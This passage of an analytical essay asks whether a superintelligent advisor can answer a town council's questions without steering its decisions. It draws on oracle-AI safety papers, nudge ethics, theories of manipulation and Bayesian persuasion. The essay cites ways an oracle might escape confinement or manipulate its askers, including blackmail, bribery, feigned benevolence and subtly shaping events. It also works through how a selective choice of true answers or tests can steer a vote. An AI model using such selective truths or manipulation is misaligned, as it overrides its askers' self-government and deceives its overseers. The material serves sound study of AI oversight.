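# Can a superior advisor answer human questions without steering the people who ask?

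## The advisor, the asker and the difference between informing and steering

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The asker is the person or body that asks it a question, reads the answer and then decides what to do. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, credits the name "oracle" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

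Suppose that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, has agreed to leave a human community's decisions alone. It will not overrule a vote or act in secret, but it may still answer questions, and the community would be foolish never to ask any. The agreement doesn't stop it from steering people through its answers, because most questions worth asking have several true ones. If the system can foresee what the askers would do with each answer, it could settle a decision by choosing which to give, without lying or breaking the literal terms of the agreement.

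People already ask much weaker systems for help with decisions. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studies people who rely on chatbots for subjective personal questions, and uses "oracle" to describe that habit of asking rather than any limit on the machine. In a preregistered experiment, where the researchers recorded their plan beforehand, participants discussed a decision for six to eight turns and sent more oracle-style messages to an AI than to a partner they believed was human. Those who described AI with warmer and more positive metaphors sent the most.

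### Why an oracle looked safer, and why it still looked dangerous

The standard treatment is by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*. They start from the premise that machines could probably become more intelligent than humans, and that a superintelligence with flawed goals would have great power to shape the future according to those goals. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they took up the narrower problem of a system that can act only by answering questions. A system with a bad goal will act on it if it can, but one that can only talk needs a human to carry out each step, and the human can refuse.

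They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous, partly because it might escape confinement and partly because it could exploit people's psychological weaknesses by talking to them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes perfect confinement and finds that the second danger remains, because the oracle's answers still reach the world. It lists social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change events until someone lets the system out. It also proposes designs meant to remove the oracle's motive or opportunity to do these things. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) returns to the 2012 argument and likewise concludes that isolating an AI as an oracle guarantees little if its goals conflict with those of its users.

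Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a more basic objection, which LessWrong summarizes. Very few of the things a system could believe about a question are correct, so a system that ends up with a correct belief must have selected it. That selection is a process with a goal, and more computing power helps achieve it. In the extreme case, the oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to answer more accurately, and everyone dies. The last steps seem too quick, since a pocket calculator also arrives at one right answer out of endlessly many wrong ones without trying to turn the matter around it into hardware. But the point about selection still holds, and it extends further than Yudkowsky took it. Several true answers usually remain after the false ones are ruled out, and something other than accuracy has to select among them.

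Most of the dangers on these lists require a system with goals of its own, typically escape. But the problem of choosing among true answers would remain even if the advisor never lied, never threatened anyone, and wanted nothing for itself.

Asking only factual questions may not keep an advisor from steering the asker. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, from an old draft by Daniel Dewey, separates an Advisor, which works out what we ought to do, from a Question-Answerer, which answers the particular question put to it, and a Predictor, which gives probabilities for future data. According to LessWrong, the Advisor and the Question-Answerer may be hard to keep separate. For example, "Is it safe?" sounds like a factual question, but answering yes or no requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which makes the answer close to a recommendation.

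### A town council and an old dam

A town council of nine has to repair an old dam or remove it. Before voting, it asks the advisor what it ought to know. The advisor knows the following (the figures are invented):

- There is a 4 percent chance that the dam has a hidden fault.
- Repair would cost 12 million and removal 9 million.
- Forty farms need the water behind the dam.
- A failure would flood 150 houses downstream.
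- For each answer the advisor could give, it can predict how the council will vote.

The prediction is the only item on the list that concerns the council. Everything else concerns the dam, and a good engineer with enough time could find most of it out.

Suppose an answer that opens with the fault and the houses will lead to a six-to-three vote for removal, while one that opens with the farms will lead to a five-to-four vote for repair. Both answers are admissible, meaning that they are true and answer the question as asked. In practice the question has thousands of admissible answers, since the advisor can vary the order, wording, length and level of detail.

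Only the council is asking here, but the farmers and householders will live with the result, and a true answer may strengthen one group against the other. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a harsher case, in which an AI advises a defender and the advice turns out to be enough to sabotage the attacker. The defender and the attacker have then swapped roles, and it is no longer obvious which of them the AI should favor. The paper adds that any real system has limited resources, so the choice of whom it serves comes before the choice of what to tell them.

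### Influence, steering and manipulation

Influence is any difference an answer makes to what the asker believes or decides, and it is the purpose of asking. If three councillors hear about the fault and change their votes, the advisor has influenced them. That alone is not grounds for complaint. A complaint has to be about why the council got this admissible answer when another would have produced a different vote.

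Three familiar cases pull the possibilities apart.

A person sees that the thermometer outside the kitchen window reads minus five and puts on a coat. The thermometer influences the person but doesn't steer them, because it can't choose among true readings or take into account that someone might put on a coat in response.

A used-car salesman truthfully tells a buyer that the tyres are new, the mileage is low and the car has had one careful owner. He doesn't mention the faulty gearbox, because nobody asked and because it would lose him the sale. This is aimed steering, which means choosing among admissible answers in order to produce a particular decision. He can do it even when he is quite unsure that it will work.

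A doctor has to tell a patient the odds of surviving an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients more often choose an operation when they hear of a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 percent fatality rate, though the two figures report the same fact. Suppose this doctor knows her patient well enough to be certain that "survival" will get consent and "fatality" will not. If she says "survival" in order to get consent, she is doing what the salesman does, perhaps from better motives. If she says it because she always follows the hospital's standard sheet, which uses that word, then consent is not her reason. But she still knows what the patient will decide and that the other wording would have reversed the decision. This is foreseen steering, which means choosing among admissible answers while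 knowing which decision each will produce, whether or not producing that decision is the reason for the choice.

The difference between aimed and foreseen steering makes little practical difference for human advisors, because they rarely know what each wording would do and so can answer innocently. The advisor in the dam case does know. Whenever it knows that two admissible answers would lead to different votes, giving either one is foreseen steering. The advisor might well avoid aimed steering by having no preference about the dam, but it would still foresee how its answer would affect the vote. Preventing foreseen steering would require something that stops the advisor from knowing the votes or from choosing the answer.

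How bad this is depends on whether it amounts to manipulation, meaning influence that is wrong because of how it works. Philosophers disagree about what counts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three families, in which manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, tricks the target, or applies pressure short of coercion. The salesman applies no real pressure, but he does manipulate on one trickery account, by Robert Noggle. On that account, a person's attention is faulty when too much of it goes to something less relevant, and a buyer looking at new tyres while the gearbox fails is a fair example. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which makes the case less clear, because the buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell but not what he left out.

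Good intentions don't excuse the doctor either. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, which is why the argument over benevolent "nudges" continues even where everyone agrees that the nudges help. Nor is she excused because she had to use some wording. The encyclopedia's counterexample to that defense is a man on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, who takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors. He couldn't avoid bumping people, but he is still responsible for that particular bump. This seems right about steering that is aimed at an outcome. The example's implications are less clear for a passenger who has no rival but can see exactly whom each way of standing will push off the train.

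Whether manipulation requires intent is also an open question, and the encyclopedia raises it about machines in particular. Suppose an algorithm tests variations of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some target, such as purchases or votes for a candidate. It may well settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that this isn't manipulation because there is no intent. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, a lack of concern for whether one's influence works by showing people reasons. On his view, proof that an advisor doesn't intend to sway the vote would not be enough to show that it isn't manipulating people. The advisor would also have to take care over how its answers influence them.

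### Three things "neutral" can mean

It is natural to want such an advisor to be neutral, but neutrality can mean at least three things. Political philosophers have distinguished them for the state, which also has to deal with people who want incompatible things. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) divides policy-making into the lawmakers' intentions, the policy they adopt and its expected results, and one can look for neutrality in any of the three. One can likewise look for it in an advisor's intentions, the answer it gives or the answer's expected results.

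An answer is neutral in effect if it leaves the decision as it was. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which applies John Rawls's distinctions to AI, recounts that Rawls thought this kind of neutrality impossible for a state and futile to pursue. For an advisor it is also undesirable, because it means having no influence. Neutrality of effect also requires a baseline to measure against. If the baseline is how the council would have voted without asking, and it would have voted for repair, then any answer that leads it to choose removal counts as biased, even one that reveals a fault nobody knew about. The vote the council would cast if it understood everything the advisor understands is a more attractive baseline, but the advisor would then have to choose its answers by the votes they produce. That would be steering aimed at an appealing target, and the council would have to trust the advisor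 about what the target was.

Neutrality of aim requires only that the advisor not choose an answer for the sake of the vote. Companies already require something similar of their chatbots. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes the company's rules for its models' behavior, includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" in one of its principles. An agenda is an aim, so the phrase covers the salesman, but it does not obviously cover the doctor reading from her sheet.

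Patten gives an example that shows how much a test of intention can miss. A legislature gives one church official status because it expects a link with the majority religion to make the state look more legitimate. It has no view on whether the church's teaching is true. The policy plainly favors one religion, even though the legislature didn't intend to favor any. An advisor might similarly follow a rule of always opening with the most precisely known figure. For the dam, that figure is the cost, and because removal is cheaper, opening with the cost gains removal two votes. The advisor foresaw this effect, though nobody intended it.

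It is also hard to check whether an advisor is steering. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that neutrality of consequences is hard to assess because outcomes are uncertain, and neutrality of intent because nobody can fully discern another's intentions. With a far superior advisor, almost all the uncertainty about outcomes falls on the council. The advisor can tell what its answer will do, but the council can't see how it would otherwise have voted or what the advisor's motive was.

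That leaves a fair procedure, meaning a rule for choosing which of the many admissible answers the council hears that treats repair and removal alike and ignores the predicted vote. This is close to what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, where the state helps or hinders rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. A practical advantage is that the council can read the rule, which it can't do with the advisor's motives. But treating the options alike presupposes a list of options, and somebody may think of lowering the water level instead. Somebody also has to choose the rule. If the advisor does, it can predict the vote under each candidate rule as easily as under each answer, so the steering moves from the choice of answer to the choice of rule.

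Rawls did not think that a state could have all three kinds of neutrality at once, and claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues build on this with eight techniques for approximating it. The techniques vary a good deal in how much they reduce an answer's usefulness. When the team assessed nine language models on 7,314 political queries, refusing to answer, the technique that comes nearest to having no influence, scored 100 percent on safety and poorly on utility, roughly as one would expect.

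The demand for neutrality is not itself neutral, since it rests on a conviction that the town's decisions belong to the town. Patten does not think this is a problem. The United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral. Having such a reason also limits how much neutrality anyone should want. Patten thinks neutrality matters but is sometimes outweighed by other things. If the advisor learned that the dam was going to fail tonight, no councillor would want it to treat repair and removal alike.

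## The argument that no presentation is neutral

An advisor accused of steering the council could reply that it had no neutral answer to give, because it had to put the facts about the dam in some order and any order would have swayed somebody. The best-known version of this inevitability argument is in *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), which uses the example of lunch in a cafeteria.

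### The cafeteria

The director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food influences what people choose. She could pick the order that she thinks will leave her customers best off, pick one at random, or maliciously pick the one that will make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would advocate the random order or the malicious one. In steps, the argument goes:

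1. The food has to be in some order, and the director decides which.
2. Every order will influence what people choose.
3. So she can't avoid influencing them.
4. Since she will influence them anyway, she does better to benefit them than to harm them or leave the result to chance.
5. So she should pick the order that will leave them best off.

Much of the evidence for step 2 concerns defaults, the rules that apply to people who don't choose. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study of an American retirement savings plan in which initial enrollment rose from 49 to 86 percent once employees had to opt out rather than opt in. An employer needs some rule for employees who don't choose, and that rule need not be a contribution of zero. Zero is also a policy, and it looks like the absence of one only because people are used to it. The employer could instead require everyone to choose, but that policy also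 affects enrollment. It produces more enrollment than an opt-in rule and less than an opt-out rule, and it forces a choice on people who would rather not make one.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but Thaler and Sunstein's stronger conclusion, that paternalism is unavoidable, doesn't follow from them. They define a policy as paternalistic if its makers select it with the goal of influencing people's choices for those people's own good. A director who arranges the food to keep the line moving has no such goal, so she isn't a paternalist, even though her arrangement still affects what people eat. Two pages later they describe what is unavoidable as "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices", which no longer requires that goal. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), a longer article from the same year, makes the same change within two sentences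 of its abstract.

The philosophers Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, untangle four terms and blame the confusion over them mainly on the argument's own proponents:

| Term | What it takes | Can one avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice environment | Any setting in which people choose | No |
| Choice architecture | Someone arranges the setting knowing how it will affect choices | Disputed |
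| Nudge | Choice architecture that people can easily resist and that benefits them by their own lights | Yes |
| Paternalism | The aim of making people better off | Yes |

They say it is true but trivial that settings influence choices, and that no critic of nudging denies it. A critic in the online magazine Cato Unbound adds that the talk of inevitability is itself framing, since people tend to accept a description as given. Thaler and Sunstein urge readers to "abandon the less interesting question of whether to be paternalistic or not", and a reader who does so concedes the point in dispute.

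The advisor's defense has the same gap. Every answer will influence the vote, but it doesn't follow that the advisor may choose its answer in order to influence the vote.

### Whose will is at work

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave the reply that later critics often repeat. They accept that the location of the dishes would have affected some people's choices anyway (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*), but they object to the calculation. Even where the effect would have been just as strong without it, they write, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Pedersen 2022, *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*). A voter misses the vote whether a snowdrift keeps her at home or a political opponent parks across her drive to keep her there, but only in the second case has somebody else decided that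 she would miss it.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls nudges manipulative, first of all because governments intend them to affect choices. Schmidt, a political philosopher, sets out the objection that nudges involve "alien control", meaning power that the people under it cannot control in turn. Nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or mandates, so it is harder for citizens to keep them in check. Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch as holding that attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation are, at first sight, as threatening to liberty as overt coercion.

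Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, defends nudging but grants the critics' main point that intended nudging is avoidable, sometimes quite easily. For example, a city can design a park for beauty and cost alone. The result may be a Zen garden that inspires meditation or an open field that inspires games, and the designers may well foresee this. Grill expects the critics not to object as long as these effects gave the designers no reason for or against the design. If that is right, the critics' objection applies to intended steering but not to steering that is merely foreseen.

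Grill doesn't think it is wrong in itself to intend to change what people do. Somebody who puts up a warning sign by a power station intends this, and nobody minds. Influencing people can be wrong, however, when the aim is none of the influencer's business. Pedersen argues similarly that choice architects contribute to people's choices whatever they do, so they may consider which choices to contribute to, provided that this falls within their legitimate sphere of control. These arguments are good defenses of a power company or a cafeteria owner. They are a much weaker defense of an advisor that has agreed to leave the town's decisions to the town, because that agreement makes the fate of the dam none of the advisor's business.

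### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles think that one version of the argument survives all this. It depends on what the person arranging the food knows.

The main character is Carolyn, a school cafeteria manager borrowed from Thaler and Sunstein. She can predict the effect of every possible layout, including the one she would get by doing nothing. A disgruntled customer, who has read a magazine article about visual cues, recognizes her layout and objects to being manipulated. Carolyn replies that she has a fairly good idea how each possible layout would steer her customers. She had to have some layout, so she was bound to steer them knowingly.

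Naïve Bill has spent one week in Heuristics School and knows the effect of only one layout. If he gets a cafeteria and uses that layout, the customer does have a complaint, because Bill could have used any other layout without knowing what it would do. Carolyn doesn't have that option because she knows the effect of every layout.

Anyone who runs a cafeteria controls where the food goes, but controlling how the layout affects people also takes knowledge. Bill controls those effects only while he is using his one trick, whereas Carolyn controls them whatever she does.

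The customer then organizes a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behavior, happen to put out the food in almost exactly her layout. Her replacement, James, is as expert as she was. He sees the layout, knows what people will choose because of it, and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles conclude that the customer has no more and no less reason to complain about James than about Carolyn. The two cases differ only in who arranged the food, since the layouts, the lunches and the managers' knowledge are nearly identical.

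This seems right, and it removes most of the difference between acting and omitting. James could foresee the effect and could have prevented it, so he is accountable for allowing it. The argument is even stronger for anything made from scratch, such as a new building, a regulation that needs a default, or any answer an advisor gives, because there is no existing version to leave alone.

The gap between intending an effect and foreseeing it is harder to close. Ivanković and Moles admit that they can't do justice to the literature on it, but they offer three considerations. A manager who displays iron-supplemented food prominently, knowing that it helps most customers but endangers the few with hemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body, is responsible for the harm even though she didn't want it. In experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, people often judged a harm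 that someone merely foresaw as if that person had intended it. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argues that once we know how each arrangement will affect choices, and have to pick one, we are in a sense forced to intend its effect.

None of these arguments quite shows that intention doesn't matter. The iron case shows that the manager is responsible for what she foresees, but we could still think worse of a manager who set out to poison people. Knobe's subjects judged foreseen harms intentional but usually not foreseen benefits, as Ivanković and Moles note, so the pattern may reflect how people assign blame more than what intention is. Blumenthal-Barby's point comes close to assuming the conclusion. Ivanković and Moles claim only that reliable prediction makes intention matter less, and they leave open how much less.

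Their conclusion is modest too. If a manager can predict what all her options will do, the fact that one of them is untouched doesn't count in its favor. Her customers can't complain, as a beginner's could, that she arranged the cafeteria with its effects in mind, but they can still complain about what she got them to eat.

### The same argument for an advisor

Ivanković and Moles mention in a footnote that AI might one day eliminate the role of choice architect, though they think this is a long way off. An advisor of the kind the council consults would do the opposite and fill the role more completely than any person could. Restated for it, their argument would run as follows:

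1. The council's question has many admissible answers, and the advisor has to give one of them or decline to answer.
2. It can predict how each councillor will vote after each answer, and after a refusal.
3. Some of these answers lead to different decisions.
4. The advisor can't get rid of its prediction or set it aside.
5. So whatever it does, it knowingly settles the decision.
6. Knowingly settling a decision is morally about the same as settling it on purpose.
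7. So the council can't object that the advisor steered it, only to the direction.

Step 2 goes well beyond what Carolyn can do. She knows that a layout will shift her customers' choices overall, but not what the disgruntled customer will choose. Ivanković and Moles compare her to casino designers, who can count on gamblers losing money overall without knowing whether a particular gambler will stay at the roulette table.

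The difference matters a good deal when a small body votes. Suppose that an advisor with Carolyn's kind of knowledge finds a wording that raises each councillor's chance of voting for removal from 50 to 60 percent. If the nine vote independently, the chance of a majority for removal rises from 50 to about 73 percent, but the town could still keep its dam. An advisor that predicts individuals may see that four votes are fixed on each side and that the ninth councillor will go with whichever danger she hears about last. It could then decide the vote by choosing which danger to mention last.

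Step 3 is not always true. Thaler and Sunstein allow that a majority will sometimes make the same choice whatever the starting point, and a council might likewise vote for removal after any admissible answer. In that case, the advisor's choice of words doesn't affect the outcome. The worry applies only to decisions that could depend on which admissible answer the council hears, but these include close votes on hard questions, where a council would want advice. The council also can't easily tell which kind of decision it is facing, because it hears only one of the answers.

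### Could the advisor not know, or not care?

Step 4 looks easiest to attack, because the town could keep the advisor from learning anything about the councillors, much as a school could refuse to hire behavioral experts as cafeteria managers. Ivanković and Moles doubt that such a ban would work as the knowledge spreads, and they require little for a prediction to count as reliable. Carolyn needs a good record of predicting which option a layout will promote most, but she can make occasional mistakes and doesn't need to quantify anything. When there are few options, a layperson can meet this standard. They imagine a prison warden who has to paint the walls, has only two colors, and has good evidence that the green calms inmates and the red provokes them.

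A superintelligence that knew nothing about these nine councillors would still know a great deal about people, and it would learn more from the way they worded their question. Withholding information about the councillors would therefore mostly turn a predictor of individuals back into a predictor of groups, which is the case Ivanković and Moles had in mind. That would still be worth something, since in the example above it is the difference between certainty and 73 percent. But it would also make the advisor less useful. To explain the danger of a hidden fault to people who have never seen inside a dam, the advisor has to anticipate what they will understand, and what they understand will greatly affect how they vote.

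Setting the prediction aside seems more promising. Grill's park designers do this when they consider only beauty and cost, and a government can formally require designers to ignore behavioral effects. Grill expects such a requirement to be difficult to monitor, because a designer can still choose based on behavioral effects when the official criteria don't settle the choice. For example, a designer who thinks the neighborhood is lonely can put the park benches close together and slightly facing each other, which costs no more and may look just as good. An advisor choosing among thousands of admissible answers would face ties like this all the time. The town could have the advisor break them at random, or try to train a system with no stake in what people decide, but both ideas have their own difficulties. Even if one of them worked perfectly, the advisor would still steer people in ways it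 foresaw, and whether that is an improvement depends on step 6.

### Does intention still matter?

The case for step 6 is strongest in a single vote. The farmers lose the same water whether the advisor wanted that result or only foresaw it. Their chance of keeping the dam was also no better if the advisor only foresaw the result, since in both cases it knew the outcome before it spoke.

Over a long series of questions, an advisor that aims at an outcome has a different effect from one that only foresees it. Suppose that the advisor wants the town to spend less. On every question it will look for the admissible answer that leads to the cheaper option, and after twenty years the town will have the budget that the advisor wanted. An advisor that follows a fixed rule about what to mention first may also favor the cheaper option for the dam, but the same rule might favor the more expensive one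 for the school. Its influence on each decision is just as real, but it does not tend to add up to a plan unless the rule itself leans one way. One can tell the two advisors apart, at least in principle, by asking what each would have said if the predicted votes had been reversed, since only the advisor with the plan would have changed its answer.

This test also helps with James, because Ivanković and Moles concede that it isn't clear whether he intends the effects of his inherited layout or merely foresees them. Although he never touched the layout, he is using it to steer people if he would have moved the trays had it promoted cake, but not if he would have left them alone regardless.

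So step 6 is too strong. Foresight is enough to make the advisor accountable for the vote, as Carolyn is for the lunches. But a town that will keep asking questions for decades also has good reason to care about the advisor's aims, because they determine how the answers will influence its later decisions.

### Can careful askers escape?

The law professor Gregory Mitchell objected early on that contextual influence is inevitable only for people who remain subject to it, and that people can reduce its effect on them. As Ivanković and Moles report his argument, asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. If giving reasons could make the councillors immune to such influence, every admissible answer would lead to the same vote, and step 3 would fail.

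Ivanković and Moles respond with the example of Jeff, a high school senior. Carolyn puts up posters about the ways a cafeteria can influence its customers and tells her staff to prompt students to think about their choices. Jeff reads the posters several days in a row and follows the advice. Then his finals and social life take over, the prompts lose their novelty, and the layout starts to affect what he chooses for lunch again. Even a more diligent Jeff couldn't reflect on every choice he was asked to think about, because his capacity for reflection is limited.

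This reply is convincing for a choice about lunch, but less so for a council deciding about a dam, which can set aside three meetings for the subject and require every member to give reasons in writing. Limited attention becomes a problem again if the council consults the advisor about everything, including parking fees, as it probably would over time. But that doesn't show that the council's nine members can't think hard about one important vote.

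The better reply is that the advisor predicts how the councillors will vote after reflecting over their three meetings, and can choose its answer accordingly. Reflection then protects them only to the extent that it makes the possible answers equivalent, which depends on how the answers differ. A councillor who hears that the dam has a 96 percent chance of being free of a hidden fault can work out that it has a 4 percent chance of having one. But if the advisor does not mention the fault at all, she cannot learn of it by reflecting on the answer.

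People who reason well can still be steered. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many of the mental shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules to reason with, and that people can drop them when they see a better way. A nudge therefore needn't damage anyone's reasoning, and somebody can design it to work through good reasoning, counting on people to guide themselves to the designer's goal. For example, a councillor who always votes for the option with the less harmful worst case is reasoning sensibly, but her votes are very easy to predict.

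Defenders of nudges often say that people can avoid a nudge they don't like. According to *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015), people can do this only if they know that someone is nudging them and have the attention and self-restraint to resist. Knowing that nudges exist in general isn't enough, because a person has to be able to spot the particular one. The council can easily remind itself before each meeting that the advisor's wording might sway it. Spotting a particular nudge will be much harder, because the council would have to know what other answers the advisor could have given and how it would have voted after hearing them.

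### Choosing a direction

An advisor can therefore truthfully say that it had to influence people somehow, but it is still accountable for where its influence leads them. Ivanković and Moles deliberately do not say which direction is right. Others have proposed standards, though mostly for governments.

Thaler and Sunstein judge an arrangement by its effect on welfare, measured as objectively as possible. They don't equate welfare with what people choose, and they cite a study in which researchers showed employees the likely retirement incomes from their own investments and from their colleagues' median choice, without saying which was which. Only 20 percent preferred their own. Thaler and Sunstein say a planner should compare the costs and benefits of each arrangement where possible. Otherwise, they suggest following what a majority would explicitly choose, making people choose, or picking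 the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

These substitutes don't help an advisor much. The council has to choose in any case, and its majority's choice would depend on the answer it hears, a kind of circularity that Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge. They treat a low number of opt-outs, which here would be councillors who later want to reverse the vote, as a sign that people are satisfied. But they also say that inertia may be the main reason defaults stick. A town that has removed its dam is unlikely to build another, even if residents regret losing the old one.

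The remaining option is to judge welfare directly, which a superior advisor might do very well. But the dam affects farmers and householders differently, so someone has to decide how to weigh their interests against each other. Grill points out that people also disagree about whether a society should aim at its own well-being at all, since it might give priority to excellence or to preserving nature. An advisor that steered people toward what it judged best for their welfare would be answering both questions for the town.

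Steering by the askers' own goals seems more respectful. Thaler and Sunstein later wrote of making people better off "as judged by themselves", which allows a planner to correct people's means but not their ends. The usual test is what people would prefer with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and no lack of willpower. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff collect objections to this test. The economist Robert Sugden argues that its conditions are ill-defined and that, even if someone could clarify them, a planner presumably couldn't know what people would then prefer. Whitman and Rizzo suggest that people may have no underlying preference in some cases, including those where framing makes a difference. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, similarly argues against Thaler and Sunstein that behavioral economists themselves have found that people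 lack a stable ranking of their options.

A far more capable advisor would presumably be better at finding out what people really prefer, but that would not solve the second problem. If a councillor prefers repair after hearing about the farms and removal after hearing about the houses, and has no deeper preference for either, there is no true preference for the advisor to steer her toward.

People's preferences also differ, so a nudge that suits most people will push others toward the wrong choice. Sunstein has suggested personalized nudges, which would require collecting a lot of private information about people. An advisor that predicts individuals could tailor a separate answer to each councillor. But this would work better for lunch, where each customer can eat something different, than for the town's only dam. Somebody would still have to combine the councillors' nine goals into one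 decision.

Under a more political standard, the advisor would need reasons it could give in public. Ivanković and Moles mention the possibility that a choice architect's reasons must be ones the people affected could understand or accept. In earlier work, Moles (2015) starts from Rawls's observation that reasonable people in liberal societies disagree deeply about what makes a life good, and defends nudges that help people fulfill duties the state may enforce anyway. For the council, "I began with the fault because none of you knew about it" would pass such a test, but "I began with the fault because that gets the dam removed" would not. An advantage of the test is that the town needn't agree about the value of farming. But an advisor with thousands of answers to choose from could probably find a respectable public reason for whichever one it had already picked. The test would constrain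 the advisor more if it had to commit to the reason before making the prediction.

### Avoiding manipulation

Ivanković and Moles think that where prediction is reliable, we can skip the debate about the form of influence and argue about its content. That goes too far if some forms are worse than others. Carolyn can't avoid steering people, but she can still choose whether to use the layout to show them the salad or to trick them about the soup. One might therefore ask only that the advisor not manipulate people. Which answers that excludes depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

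If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as hypnosis supposedly does, then true answers to a question will almost never count as manipulation. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) uses a broader test, under which a statement is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. An advisor could pass this test too by giving the council plenty to think about, all of it pointing toward removal.

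Other philosophers look at whether the influence makes people respond worse to the reasons they have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. In the strictest, Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally getting people to fall short in responding to their reasons, which includes doing the right thing for the wrong reason as well as doing the wrong thing. On this view, an advisor that knew the dam had to go because of the fault, but won the council's votes by dwelling on the savings, would have manipulated the council into a correct decision.

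Pressure accounts raise a different problem. In an early one, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor fails to convince a patient to take a drug, but the patient takes it anyway because refusing would upset the doctor. He could refuse, but the doctor's role and authority make it awkward. A superior advisor could have this effect without showing displeasure. If everyone knows that it understands dams better than they ever will, even a slight hint of its opinion may make it hard for them to vote the other way.

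The trickery account, on which a manipulator induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or badly directed attention, is the easiest for the advisor to follow. Its supporters disagree about whether the influence must lead people into what the manipulator regards as a mistake or into what is in fact a mistake. The difference can matter a lot with human advisors, since a sincere but foolish one may mislead everyone. With an advisor that is nearly always right about the facts, the two standards will seldom give different results on factual matters. The political theorist Keith Dowding offers a similar test, which forbids persuaders from appealing to reasons they don't accept themselves. Put positively, the advisor should tell the council what it itself considers relevant and give each point the prominence it thinks the point deserves.

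Two skeptics about the wrongness of manipulation would demand less of the advisor. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because much of it smooths ordinary social life. Sophie Gibert holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. But the town's right to make its own decisions is at stake here, so Gibert's view still leaves the worry about whether a decision reflects the town's will or the advisor's.

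Giving each point its due prominence is probably the best of these standards, and it would stop the advisor from burying the fault in a footnote. But it doesn't determine what should come first. A 4 percent chance of losing 150 houses is an expected loss of six houses, and removal would certainly take the water from forty farms. To decide which deserves more prominence, the advisor has to answer two questions that the council was going to settle by voting: how much a farm matters compared with a house, and how much a small chance of disaster matters compared with a certain loss.

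## Choosing which truths to tell and which to leave out

A superintelligent advisor has to leave out most of what it knows about a dam, because no council could read it all. Any omission may change votes, even if everything in the answer is true. Economists have closely studied whether a council that reasons carefully, and knows that the advisor is selecting facts, could correct for this. Their work only partly supports the idea that it could.

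### A test that finds too many faults

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks guilt is 30 percent likely and will convict if that estimate rises to 50 percent or more. The law requires the prosecutor to report his findings in full, so he can't lie or hide results, but he chooses what to investigate.

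The same numbers apply to the dam if the council is more worried than before and now thinks a hidden fault is 30 percent likely. It will remove the dam if that figure reaches 50 percent and repair it otherwise. The advisor wants removal whether or not the dam is faulty, and it can choose between two tests. One is a scan of the concrete, which is always right. The other is a check for water seeping out at the foot of the dam, which happens with every faulty dam and with three out of seven sound ones. The council knows how reliable both tests are and what the advisor wants, and it will hear the full result of whichever test the advisor chooses.

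Of 1,000 towns in this position, 300 have faulty dams. With no test, every council repairs its dam. With the scan, 300 councils remove their dams. The seepage test finds seepage in all 300 faulty dams and in 300 of the 700 sound ones. Half of the 600 seeping dams are faulty, so a council that learns of seepage puts the chance of a fault at 50 percent and votes for removal. By choosing the seepage test, the advisor can tell every council only true things and still get removal 60 percent of the time, twice as often as with the scan.

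No other test would lead to removal more often. Councils choose repair only when they are certain their dam is sound, so every council with a faulty dam votes to remove it. Those that vote for removal are exactly at their threshold, so the advisor has given them no more evidence than they needed. In general, the highest removal rate the advisor can achieve is the council's initial estimate divided by its threshold, which here is 30/50, or 60 percent. With the same threshold and the 4 percent estimate from the original example, the maximum would be 8 percent.

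### Why the council is not deceived

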